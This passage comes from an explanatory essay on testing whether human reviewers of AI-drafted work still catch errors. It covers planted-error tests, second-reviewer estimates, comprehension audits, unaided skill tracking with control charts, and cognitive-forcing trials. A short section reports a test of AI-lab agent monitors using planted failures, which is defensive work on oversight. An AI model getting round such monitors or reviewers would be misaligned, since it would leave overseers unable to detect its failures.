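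The clinic next needs to write realistic cases. It could take a good reply about a cough and delete the sentence about lisinopril, leaving the length and tone much as they were. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design worth copying, although it tests AI reviewers of scientific papers instead of people. Each paper comes in one clean version and three versions with four planted errors each. Across those three versions, each of four error types appears once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. The clean versions show how often a reviewer raises a false alarm. A clinic would give each version to a different doctor and plant only one error per reply, since replies are short.

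A firm also has to choose how often to plant errors. If 2% of drafts contain one, a doctor who reviews 200 drafts a week will see about four. A higher rate gives results sooner, but it takes more of her time and makes her queue less like an ordinary one. The errors should arrive at irregular intervals, and she should not be able to spot them from the patient's name or the time of day.

Planted errors carry a risk that projected images of guns don't, because a letter with an error in it can reach a patient. The safest option is to invent a patient, so that the replies are never sent to anyone. If the clinic alters drafts for real patients, the software must be unable to send the altered version. When the doctor approves it, the software should hold the reply, notify her of the test and show her the original draft to review, just as the airport screener looks at the bag again. The clinic should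 exclude urgent messages from the tests and keep planted errors out of medical records and any data used to improve the software. A software firm should plant bugs only in a copy of the program that nobody can release.

The removal step has to be very reliable. Suppose the clinic plants 1,000 errors a year in replies to real patients and its doctors catch 60%. The doctors will approve the other 400 faulty replies, and only the software will stop those from reaching patients. If it fails once in 1,000 times, a patient will receive a planted error about every two and a half years.

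A doctor should get credit for a hit only if she finds the planted error, not if she just edits the reply. The clinic also needs to measure her false-alarm rate on drafts that an experienced colleague has checked and found sound. With both rates, it can calculate her sensitivity (d′) and see whether a lower hit rate comes from worse judgement or just a higher flagging threshold.

Finally, the clinic should show her each error she missed and the evidence that would have exposed it. If she keeps missing drug side effects and catches everything else, she probably needs teaching. If her misses are scattered and come mostly on Friday afternoons, her workload is a more likely cause.

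### Who has tried this with AI drafts

Most published tests that plant errors in AI drafts are one-off experiments. Biro's simulation used planted errors in medicine, and Beck and colleagues used them in a task much like data labelling, but neither study added them to reviewers' real work.

In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney suggests that banks plant errors from time to time and share the results anonymously with the whole team. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check, since high confidence with low accuracy is a warning sign. The article names no bank that does this, though banks seem to know about the problem. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that most threatened their AI safety framework, and 21% chose a skills gap.

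In *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a way to check that human review of AI decisions is meaningful, but only as an option to consider.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, Apollo Research, planted failures in records of AI agents' activity to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Other industries already have to run similar tests. US clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples with known results alongside patients' samples, without being told those results.

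Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all of the agents' activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. This would also count errors that nobody had a chance to catch. At the software company described earlier, people reviewed only 68% of code changes. If they caught 60% of the errors in those changes, they would catch only 41% of all errors (0.68 × 0.60), but a firm that planted errors only in its reviewers' queues would report a catch rate of 60%.

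A firm can also do a rough check without planting errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong, because someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't really reviewing. The firm has to wait until the reviewer has seen enough drafts for this comparison. If 2% of drafts are faulty and a reviewer catches 60% of those, she has about a 9% chance of finding nothing in 200 drafts. In 400 drafts, the chance is under 1%.

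### How many planted errors a firm needs

Suppose a doctor finds 18 of 30 planted errors. Her estimated hit rate is 60%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 30) ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percentage points. Her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%, so it would be unfair to rank her below a colleague who found 21.

Detecting a decline takes more errors still. If the true hit rate falls from p₁ to p₂, and p is the average of the two, the number of planted errors needed in each period is

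n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of declaring a change when there was none, and the 0.842 gives the firm an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Fall in the hit rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 50% | 39 |
| From 80% to 60% | 82 |
| From 80% to 70% | 294 |

With only 30 planted errors in each period, the clinic would have about a 40% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%.

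A doctor who sees four planted errors a week needs about 20 weeks to see 82, so comparing two periods would take most of a year. Ten doctors together would see 82 in about two weeks. Planted errors are therefore much better for following a team than for judging one person. Airports can test individual screeners because each sees so many bags, and those in the European study averaged 345 projected images every six months.

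The calculation also assumes that the errors are equally hard in both periods. If the clinic writes new cases for June and they happen to be harder than January's, its doctors will seem to have got worse. It could avoid this by writing all 164 cases at once and randomly choosing 82 for each period.

### How planted errors can mislead

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested software that turns questions into database queries and decides whether the answers are safe to release. The checks that relied on an AI's judgement withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had produced by itself. Software did the checking in this test, so the gap could be larger or smaller for people. Still, the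 result is consistent with the airport results, and a firm shouldn't report its score on planted errors as the share of real errors it catches.

Reviewers may also learn what the tests look like. If every planted error is a missing drug, a doctor will start checking the medication list and perhaps pay less attention to everything else. Her score will rise even though she has become worse at finding other errors. New cases help, and Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest test images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

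The test can also change the behaviour it measures. The ideal reviewer described earlier misses 45% of errors when 2% of drafts are faulty and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the firm plants as many errors as occur naturally and she takes them just as seriously, she should lower her flagging threshold and miss only about 32%, while her false alarms would roughly double. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but her score would reflect how she works during the programme, and she may go back to missing 45% when the planting stops.

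To find out whether the tests improve ordinary review, the clinic could plant errors for randomly chosen teams and not for others, then have someone count the real errors left in each group's replies. This comparison matters most, but neither the airport study nor the proposals for AI drafts include it.

Secret tests can easily damage trust. A doctor who finds out that her employer has been feeding her false information may start to wonder which of her patients are real, so the clinic should tell its doctors that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which. The screeners in the European study knew they were being tested. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, but this gives people a reason to look for signs of a test instead of errors, and to warn each other when they spot a test. With 30 planted errors per person, many of the penalties would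 also be due to chance.

### Counting real errors with a second reviewer

A second reviewer can help a firm estimate how many natural errors it misses. Two people check the same drafts separately, and someone confirms that the errors they report are real. Suppose the first reviewer finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, including 16 that the first also found.

The first reviewer found 16 of the second reviewer's 20 errors, which suggests that she catches about 80% of errors in general. If her 24 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 30. In general,

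estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

which here is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. Together they found 28 different errors (24 + 20 − 16), so about two remain. The second reviewer's estimated hit rate is 20/30, or 67%. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone means that the total could be anywhere from 28 to about 33.

The main assumption is that an error the first reviewer misses is no harder than average for the second to find. That's rarely true. Suppose the drafts also contained ten omissions that neither reviewer could have noticed. The reviewers would still have found 24 and 20 errors, with 16 in common, and the estimate would still be 30. But the true total would be 40, so their real hit rates would be 60% and 50%. When some errors are hard for both reviewers to find, the estimate is too low and the reviewers look better than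 they are.

AI reviewers have this problem too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak could count those seven only because he had planted them, which is a good reason to combine planted errors with second reviews. He didn't measure false alarms, so a firm can't tell how much time running several systems would waste.

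The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on drug doses and the other on tone, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will overestimate how many remain.

Both reviewers should start from the original AI draft, and neither should see the other's edits. They may still both accept the same plausible but incorrect paragraph. The second reviewer could reduce this risk by reading the patient's message and record before she opens the draft, though the clinic would then be comparing two ways of working.

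Second reviews take a lot of time when errors are rare. If 2% of drafts contain one error each, both reviewers have to check about 1,500 drafts to cover 30 errors. At three minutes per draft, the second reviewer alone would need 75 hours. Planting errors produces results much sooner, but it only tests whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant.

### Asking reviewers to explain what they approved

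Neither method shows whether someone who approved a sound draft understood it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield suggest questioning the person to find out. They designed these audits for companies that develop the most advanced AI, where the people responsible for a piece of work may have read very little of the code behind it.

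An independent auditor picks a piece of work and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them to a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, with too little notice for them to learn the material first. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display things, but not to answer the questions. If they fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they understand it. The results must not count against anyone in a performance review.

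For a doctor, the audit could be a five-minute conversation about a reply she approved that morning. A colleague might ask which other causes of the cough she considered, what she looked up and what would have made her reject the draft. From her answers, the colleague could distinguish problems that produce the same result in a planted-error test, such as not opening the medication list and not knowing that lisinopril can cause a cough.

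Audits might also make people more careful, because they know they may have to explain their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But the audits are only a proposal, and no trial has shown that they reduce errors.

If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

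1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A few audits can therefore reveal a widespread lack of understanding, but they will often miss an occasional one. A single failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are.

The proposed audits also test the understanding of a team, not of each person. A team passes if at least one member can answer each important question, so one well-informed engineer could hide that her colleagues approve code they don't understand. A clinic where each doctor approves replies alone would have to question the doctors individually. It would also have to question them soon after they approve the replies, because a doctor who understood all 60 replies she approved on Tuesday may have forgotten them by Friday.

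## Testing unaided skill and tracking it over time

Questioning a doctor about a reply shows whether she understood it on the day she approved it. To find out whether her skill is fading, the clinic has to test her more than once, and without AI, because her results with AI reflect both her skill and the software's.

In Gan and Gan's simulation, staff who have the intermediate checker catch 50.0% of errors on their own and 91.1% with it. The table shows what Gan and Gan's formula implies if these staff lose half of the skill they gained from training.

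| | Errors caught without the checker | Errors caught with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 91% |
| Half the trained skill lost, same checker | 33% | 87% |
| Half the trained skill lost, better checker | 33% | 92% |

In the last row, an update has raised the share of errors the checker catches by itself from 80% to 88%. A manager who saw only the right-hand column would think her staff had improved.

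*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar result with real people playing a board game. Players with AI help finished with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, against 21.52 for players without it, and they rated their own performance higher. In later rounds without AI, they had no reliable advantage. Across 97 participants, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (ρ = −0.307). Weaker players may have relied on the AI more, so this doesn't prove that the AI harmed anyone's play. But a firm that ranked its staff by their scores with AI could place some less skilled people above more skilled ones.

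In the logic-puzzle study described earlier, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people's scores while using AI were higher than their later unaided scores by an average of 0.22 puzzles a minute, or about 6%. That gap is small, but a firm can't know the size of its own gap until it tests people without the AI.

### Setting up the tests

The clinic first has to decide which skills it still needs. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, is asking this about clinicians. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, said at the same conference that he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over 15 or 20 years, the technology improved enough that surgeons could handle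 many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A test of open surgery might have measured a real loss of skill that mattered less every year. But a doctor who approves AI drafts needs to be able to notice a missing drug side effect for as long as the drafts sometimes omit one.

Suppose a clinic has ten doctors and every quarter gives each of them 20 patient messages with the relevant records. Ten messages contain a problem that a good reply must mention, such as a cough caused by lisinopril, and ten don't. Each doctor answers five of each kind from scratch and the other five with an AI draft. A reply that mentions the problem counts as a hit, and a reply that raises a problem that isn't there counts as a false alarm. At four minutes a message, the test takes each doctor 80 minutes.

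Experienced doctors should agree on the right answers beforehand, without relying on the AI. Each message should go to some doctors with a draft and to others without one, so that neither condition gets the easier cases. No doctor should see a case twice. To learn how its doctors would cope when the software fails, the clinic also needs to include the kinds of cases that make it fail, which will often be unfamiliar.

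A clinic should run the first round of tests before it introduces the software. A clinic that already uses AI drafts has missed that chance, but it can still measure any further decline.

Between tests, the clinic should record how many replies each doctor writes herself and how much feedback she gets. Job titles and attendance at training courses are poor substitutes for these records. Gan and Gan cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which in 2013 encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

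### What the checker adds

Gan and Gan's method works best where an automated checker helps people find errors and the firm can switch it off. The firm calculates d′ from the hit and false-alarm rates in both conditions. In the example above, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the results are

without the checker: d′ = z(0.500) + z(0.95) = 0 + 1.645 = 1.645

with the checker: d′ = z(0.911) + z(0.95) = 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993

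The model adds evidence in squared d′, so the firm squares both d′ values and subtracts. The difference, 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25, estimates what the checker adds. Untrained people would achieve 0.25 of the 2.71 that people achieve alone, so trained skill accounts for the remaining 2.46.

Next, the firm scores the checker alone on the same cases. If its squared d′ is also 6.25, people are using all the information it provides. If people with the checker instead catch only 85% of errors, their squared d′ is about 7.19, so the checker adds 4.48, which is about 1.8 less than the 6.25 it scores alone.

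The shortfall may arise partly because the checker and the reviewers overlap, for example by relying on the same out-of-date records. Reviewers may also defer to the checker. A checker that shows only "pass" or "fail" can cause part of the shortfall too, because it gives reviewers less information than a graded score would.

To separate overlap from deference, the firm can look at the errors that the checker wrongly passes. If people catch these when they work alone but miss them when the checker is on, they are probably deferring to it. If they miss them either way, they and the checker probably share a blind spot. If the checker instead adds more than its own score, people and software are complementing each other, and the firm can no longer assume that their evidence is simply additive.

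These measurements require many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of the unaided d′ at about 0.25. The true value could plausibly lie between about 1.16 and 2.13, which at a 5% false-alarm rate means a hit rate between 31% and 69%. Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms. The shortfall is harder to measure because it combines the errors of three tests. With 100 cases of each kind in each test, its standard error would be around 2, so a shortfall of 1.8 could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many cases, the standard error would be about 0.65, and the firm could take the result seriously.

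A single doctor will never take a test that long, so the method is more useful for a department or a whole firm. Gan and Gan present it as an unvalidated proposal.

The checker also needs regular tests. If its own d′ falls on new cases from current work, it has probably become less suited to that work, even if nobody has reported a fault.

### Spotting a slow decline

The clinic's ten doctors together see 50 problem cases a quarter without AI. Suppose they caught 80% of them before the software arrived. A standard quality-control chart raises an alarm when a result falls more than three standard errors below the baseline:

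0.80 − 3 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) ≈ 0.63

The alarm would go off only if the doctors caught 31 or fewer of the 50. If their true hit rate fell to 70%, that would happen in only about 14% of quarters, and the clinic would have a 55% chance of going a whole year without an alarm.

The limit is so insensitive because it treats each quarter separately. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small shortfalls across quarters. The clinic sets a reference value of 37.5, halfway between the 40 hits it expects at 80% and the 35 it would expect at 70%. Each quarter, it subtracts the actual number of hits from 37.5 and adds the result to a running total. If the total drops below zero, the clinic resets it to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 8.

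| Quarter | Problems caught, of 50 | Below the 63% limit? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (80%) | No | 0 |
| 2 | 39 (78%) | No | 0 |
| 3 | 37 (74%) | No | 0.5 |
| 4 | 35 (70%) | No | 3.0 |
| 5 | 36 (72%) | No | 4.5 |
| 6 | 34 (68%) | No | 8.0 (alarm) |

With a threshold of 8, both charts give a false alarm about once in 400 quarters. After a sudden fall to 70%, the running total takes about four quarters on average to raise the alarm, and the fixed limit takes about seven. A clinic that would rather have more false alarms than wait a year could set a lower threshold.

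Pooling staff detects a fall even faster. If four similar clinics combined their results, they would have 200 problem cases a quarter. The fixed limit would rise to 71.5%, and a fall to 70% would have about a 70% chance of triggering an alarm in the first quarter.

However, a pooled figure can't show who needs help. A team average of 70% could mean that all ten doctors are at 70%, or that eight are still at 80% and two have dropped to 30%. The clinic can check by adding up each doctor's results over a year. A doctor at 80% would catch about 16 of her 20 problem cases and one at 30% would catch about 6, so even this small sample would usually reveal a drop that large.

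With either chart, a baseline from only 50 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the clinic should run a larger first round. Using 200 cases would halve the margin. The clinic should also chart false alarms to tell lost skill from a shift in the flagging threshold.

### Was it the AI?

An alarm shows that scores have fallen but not why. The new cases may be harder, or good reviewers may have left. If two of ten reviewers score 88% and the rest score 78%, the average is 80%. If newcomers who score 60% replace those two, the average drops to 74.4%, although nobody has lost any skill. The firm can partly account for turnover by tracking the scores of reviewers who were there throughout.

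Practice on the test raises scores, which can hide a loss of skill. In the logic-puzzle study, people in the group without AI solved 1.95 more puzzles a minute in the last phase than in the first. Those who could get AI help cheaply gained only 1.32. A firm that tested only the second group would have seen its staff improve and, without a comparison group, had no sign that AI might have held them back. The difference between the groups was only weak evidence of harm (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test).

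A firm can create such a comparison by introducing the AI in stages and randomly choosing which teams get it first. Suppose both groups initially score 80% on unaided work.

| | Before | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that got AI at the start | 80% | 73% | −7 points |
| Teams still waiting for it | 80% | 78% | −2 points |

Harder cases, ordinary turnover and practice on the test should affect both groups about equally, so the estimated effect of the AI is −5 points. Gan and Gan recommend randomising groups of teams rather than individuals, since colleagues pick up each other's habits. They also recommend adjusting for the date, because in a staged rollout more people have the AI as time passes.

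Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, also withdraw the AI in stages. Some people always have it, some never do, some start on different dates, and some stop on different dates. This design lets a firm measure two effects on the same day.

- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who have never had it. If the first group is right 75% of the time and the second 80%, the effect is −5 points.
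- The habituation effect compares people who have had the AI all along with people who get it for the first time that day. If long-time users are right 86% of the time and first-time users 90%, the effect is −4 points.

Skill loss should appear in the skilling effect and complacency mainly in the habituation effect, but neither number is conclusive. Long-time users might do worse because they have stopped questioning the AI or because they have started ignoring its good advice, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out which. A fall in performance after the AI is withdrawn could also reflect less effort rather than lost skill, as may have happened in Poland.

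Switching the AI on and off at random for each case is easier, but it can't measure the skilling effect, because everyone has been exposed to the AI. The endoscopists in Japan worked under similar conditions. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, and only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. Their own design spreads people over many small groups, so a clinic with ten doctors couldn't use it, and it assumes that nobody updates the software during the trial.

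The lack of a comparison group also limits *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Rani and colleagues, 2026), in which people checked claims with AI help. The AI made people more accurate immediately, but their accuracy before using it in each session didn't detectably improve over the weeks. Their accuracy on new claims right after using it declined. The decline might be due to the AI, boredom or harder claims. The results show that the timing of a test matters, so a clinic should always test its doctors at the same point in the working day.

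According to Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), a newer Norwegian study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and, unlike the Polish study, found no significant change in their unaided performance. But the sample was small, and gains from practice or easier cases could have offset a loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues question the Polish study for a different reason. An earlier randomised trial had found that this class of AI didn't help doctors detect more, which makes it harder to explain why they would come to depend on it.

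### How fast skill fades and how much to keep in reserve

Once a firm has several rounds of results, it can estimate how fast skill fades. Gan and Gan take the unaided squared d′, subtract what untrained people score, and call the rest skill. In their model,

next period's skill = q × this period's skill + what practice and training add

where q is the share that survives. If a group's skill falls from 3.00 to 2.43 over two quarters with almost no practice, then q² = 0.81 and q = 0.9, a loss of 10% a quarter. To stay at 3.00, the group would need enough practice to add 0.30 each quarter. With records of practice and training, the firm can estimate from the same data how much each of them adds.

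Chance errors in the scores make q look too low. Someone who did well by luck in March will usually do worse in June, which looks like forgetting. If only 80% of the variation in scores is real, a true q of 0.9 would appear as about 0.72 in a simple regression, and the firm would think it was losing 28% of its skill a quarter. Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half as a check on the other. Even so, one test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases can't detect the loss of 0.37 per period in their example, because the standard error of the squared d′ is about 0.8. The firm has to wait longer between tests or pool scores from more people.

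The estimate of q also determines how much skill a firm needs in reserve while it waits for retraining. The 37% reserve mentioned earlier assumes a loss of 10% per period and training that first helps four periods after the checker fails. If the firm needs a skill level of 1, staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To have 1 left at the last of those points, they must start with

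1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

In general, the starting stock is the required skill divided by q^(L − 1), where L is the number of periods until help arrives.

Suppose the firm wants its staff to catch at least half of all errors without the checker, at a 5% false-alarm rate. This requires a skill of 2.46, so they must start with 2.46 × 1.372 ≈ 3.37, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 60%. If their hit rate is only 50% on the day the checker fails, it will fall to about 41% by the fourth period. A 90% target would require a skill of 8.31 before any reserve, more than three times the skill needed for 50%.

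The reserve depends heavily on the two estimates. With the mistaken q of 0.72, the firm would think it needed 2.68 instead of 1.372. If help took eight periods instead of four, it would actually need 2.09. It needs less if newly trained people are already due to arrive, the failure will be short, or working without the checker gives people enough practice to stop the decline. The last is quite likely for reviewers, who would be finding errors by themselves all day, though they may get little feedback on the ones they miss.

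### Who tests people without AI

In October 2025, Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, predicted that through 2026 the loss of critical-thinking skills would lead half of the world's organisations to require "AI-free" skills assessments. Gartner's explanation is mostly about hiring. An assessment at that stage would show whether a candidate can think without AI, but not whether an employee's skill has declined since she joined.

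The clearest examples from practice also come from hiring. The software company Botpress replaced its take-home tests with live coding sessions because candidates were completing them with AI and showing little work of their own, according to IT Brew's *How to test IT job candidates in the era of AI*. IT Brew's *IT pros turn to live tests to find true talent* says that the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants reportedly requires people to take assessments in person to rule out AI help.

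Some live hiring tests allow AI. Larridin, which makes a platform for AI proficiency, brings candidates in for a 90-minute problem and gives them $100 or $200 in AI credits to solve it. A school in Massachusetts watches candidates merge two files but lets them use any tool they like. The Irish Times' *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (2026) reports that candidates for non-technical jobs now have to show how they would use AI tools. Gartner predicted that by 2027, 75% of hiring processes would test proficiency with AI. Employers may reasonably want both kinds of test, but only a test without AI gives them a baseline for unaided skill.

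The examples for people already in their jobs are looser. Atlassian had about 120 people work one day with AI and one day without it. Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days* presents this as a way for teams to learn where AI helps them, not as a test of skill. A firm could turn the day without AI into a rough test by having someone score the work, though one day a year would yield far too few cases for the charts above. TechTarget's *How businesses can get ahead of potential AI deskilling* advises firms to keep some processes AI-free, which would give staff practice but would measure their skill only if someone checked the results.

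Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. To know whether the safeguards work, a hospital would need to test physicians without AI before and after introducing them, and preferably also test physicians on a ward that doesn't have them yet.

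## Ways of working that keep reviewers attentive and practised

A clinic that knows why its doctors miss errors can choose a remedy that addresses the cause. Most trials so far have tested remedies for deference to the draft, and most of those measured only immediate improvement.

### Deciding before the draft appears

A doctor who has already thought "I should check her medications" has something to compare the draft with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

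Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. Researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears. Participants did about equally well with each of the three obstacles.

| | No AI | AI suggestion shown immediately | AI suggestion with cognitive forcing |
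|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing would lower total accuracy whenever the AI is wrong less than about 21% of the time. An office whose AI is wrong less often than that would then need another reason to use forcing, such as missed errors doing far more harm than false alarms.

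Forcing designs don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) ran a trial that more closely resembled review. Participants used four research summaries to write a short essay about the four-day working week. One group could ask a chatbot to write text from the start. Another group could only get coaching from the chatbot until their essay contained a position and a supporting argument. Everyone then checked, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same research, four of which were flawed.

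Both groups found about 49% of the flaws. Those who had to write first spent 4.8 minutes longer on the essay but checked the passages in 17.4 minutes, compared with 22.2 for the other group, so the total time was the same. Su and colleagues suggest that early thinking made the later checking easier. But people who wrote the whole essay without AI, and so did all of the thinking themselves, took 21.0 minutes to check the passages, so something else may explain the faster checking.

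Making reviewers wait does not ensure that they think. Su and colleagues gave a further group the same delays, regardless of what they had written. Among 60 of these people, 16 had still written nothing when the chatbot became available. If a clinic locks each draft for 30 seconds, its doctors may use the time to answer email. Asking them to type a few words, such as "drug side effect?", at least leaves evidence that they thought about the case.

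### Giving a reason for each decision

Reviewers can also explain their decisions after they see the draft. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had university students write a research proposal and gave each of them eight AI suggestions. The researchers had made four of the suggestions bad on purpose, including one that cited studies that didn't exist. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason each time.

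Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who didn't. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% against 81%), though that difference could be due to chance. Counting each rejection as a flag, their d′ was about 1.31, against 0.49 without reasons, so they were better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones rather than just more suspicious of everything. This is the strongest result for any of these remedies, but it comes from one classroom exercise and doesn't show whether students judged better afterwards.

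The drawback was that the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five among students who rejected at least one suggestion. That is roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion, which would be a lot for a doctor who has forty seconds per message.

Some students avoided the effort. Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, and typical reasons for accepting a flawed one were "worth adding" and "it's reasonable." Others wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, which led to the right decision but doesn't show that they had seen the flaw. A reviewer with 60 drafts to check could paste the same sentence into every box. A firm could ask for reasons only on risky drafts and have someone read a sample of those reasons.

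The choice of question may matter too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, what-if questions about changing a step, both kinds or none. Those asked about assumptions accepted less faulty work than those asked what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people asked no questions.

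The study's adjusted analysis gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy instead of the highest and reverses the tasks' order of difficulty, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until they resolve this, the trial only weakly supports either kind of question. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a firm shouldn't choose between such prompts by asking which its staff prefer.

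### Warnings, explanations and marked passages

A warning is the easiest remedy to add, and probably one of the weakest. All the students in Tao's study saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, and those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. The note may have helped a little, since the study had no group without it to compare. The "Early Draft" label in Atlassian's study worked much better, but its readers saw it on only one proposal. If every draft carries the same label, reviewers will probably stop noticing it.

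*AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced deference only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A paragraph on why coughs linger after a cold gives the doctor more to read but nothing to check it against. A list of the patient's current drugs and their start dates beside the draft would let her check the draft in seconds.

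Software could also mark the passages where its confidence is lowest. The meal experiment came closest to testing this. Some of the people who saw suggestions immediately also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but they did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

Marks draw attention to some errors and away from others. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors in unmarked drafts. The software then marks 40% of the errors, and she catches 85% of those. If she stays just as careful with the rest, she catches 70% overall. If she relaxes and catches only 35% of the unmarked ones, her total falls to 55%, which is lower than the 60% she caught without marks. Software also can't highlight text that was omitted, so the missing lisinopril would stay unmarked unless the software listed topics the draft had left out.

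### Shorter sessions, rotation and second reviewers

In the flight simulation described earlier, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes. The experiment didn't test shorter sessions, but its result is a reason to try short blocks of review with no phone calls. A firm can plant errors in drafts to check whether its own reviewers miss more towards the end of a session.

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. They propose rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. In American Banker, Leigh Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for missed errors, and bringing in outside experts, who haven't grown used to the software. Mitchell and colleagues ran no trial, and Coney offers practical advice that a firm would have to test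 for itself.

When doctors rotate between patients, one who takes over a colleague's messages on Thursday doesn't know what happened on Tuesday. Doctors would avoid this if they kept the same patients and alternated between reviewing AI drafts and writing replies themselves.

Two reviewers can catch fewer errors than one if each relies on the other. Suppose each catches 60% of errors when working alone. If they work independently and every error is equally hard to catch, together they catch 84%. But if the second reviewer sees that a colleague has approved the drafts and properly checks only one in four of them, the pair catches 66%. If the first reviewer also relaxes because someone else will look, and her rate falls to 45%, the pair catches only 53%, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone, and costs more. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's verdict,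 and the firm should save double review for drafts where a mistake would be expensive.

### Sending only the risky drafts to people

All of these remedies take time, which can cancel out the time the AI saved. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives American Banker the example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. A firm can free up time by having people check only the drafts that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were.

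This should also make errors more common in the queue. The ideal reviewer described earlier has a d′ of 1.90, and for her a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm. In this example, 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the software sends her the 300 it rates as riskiest.

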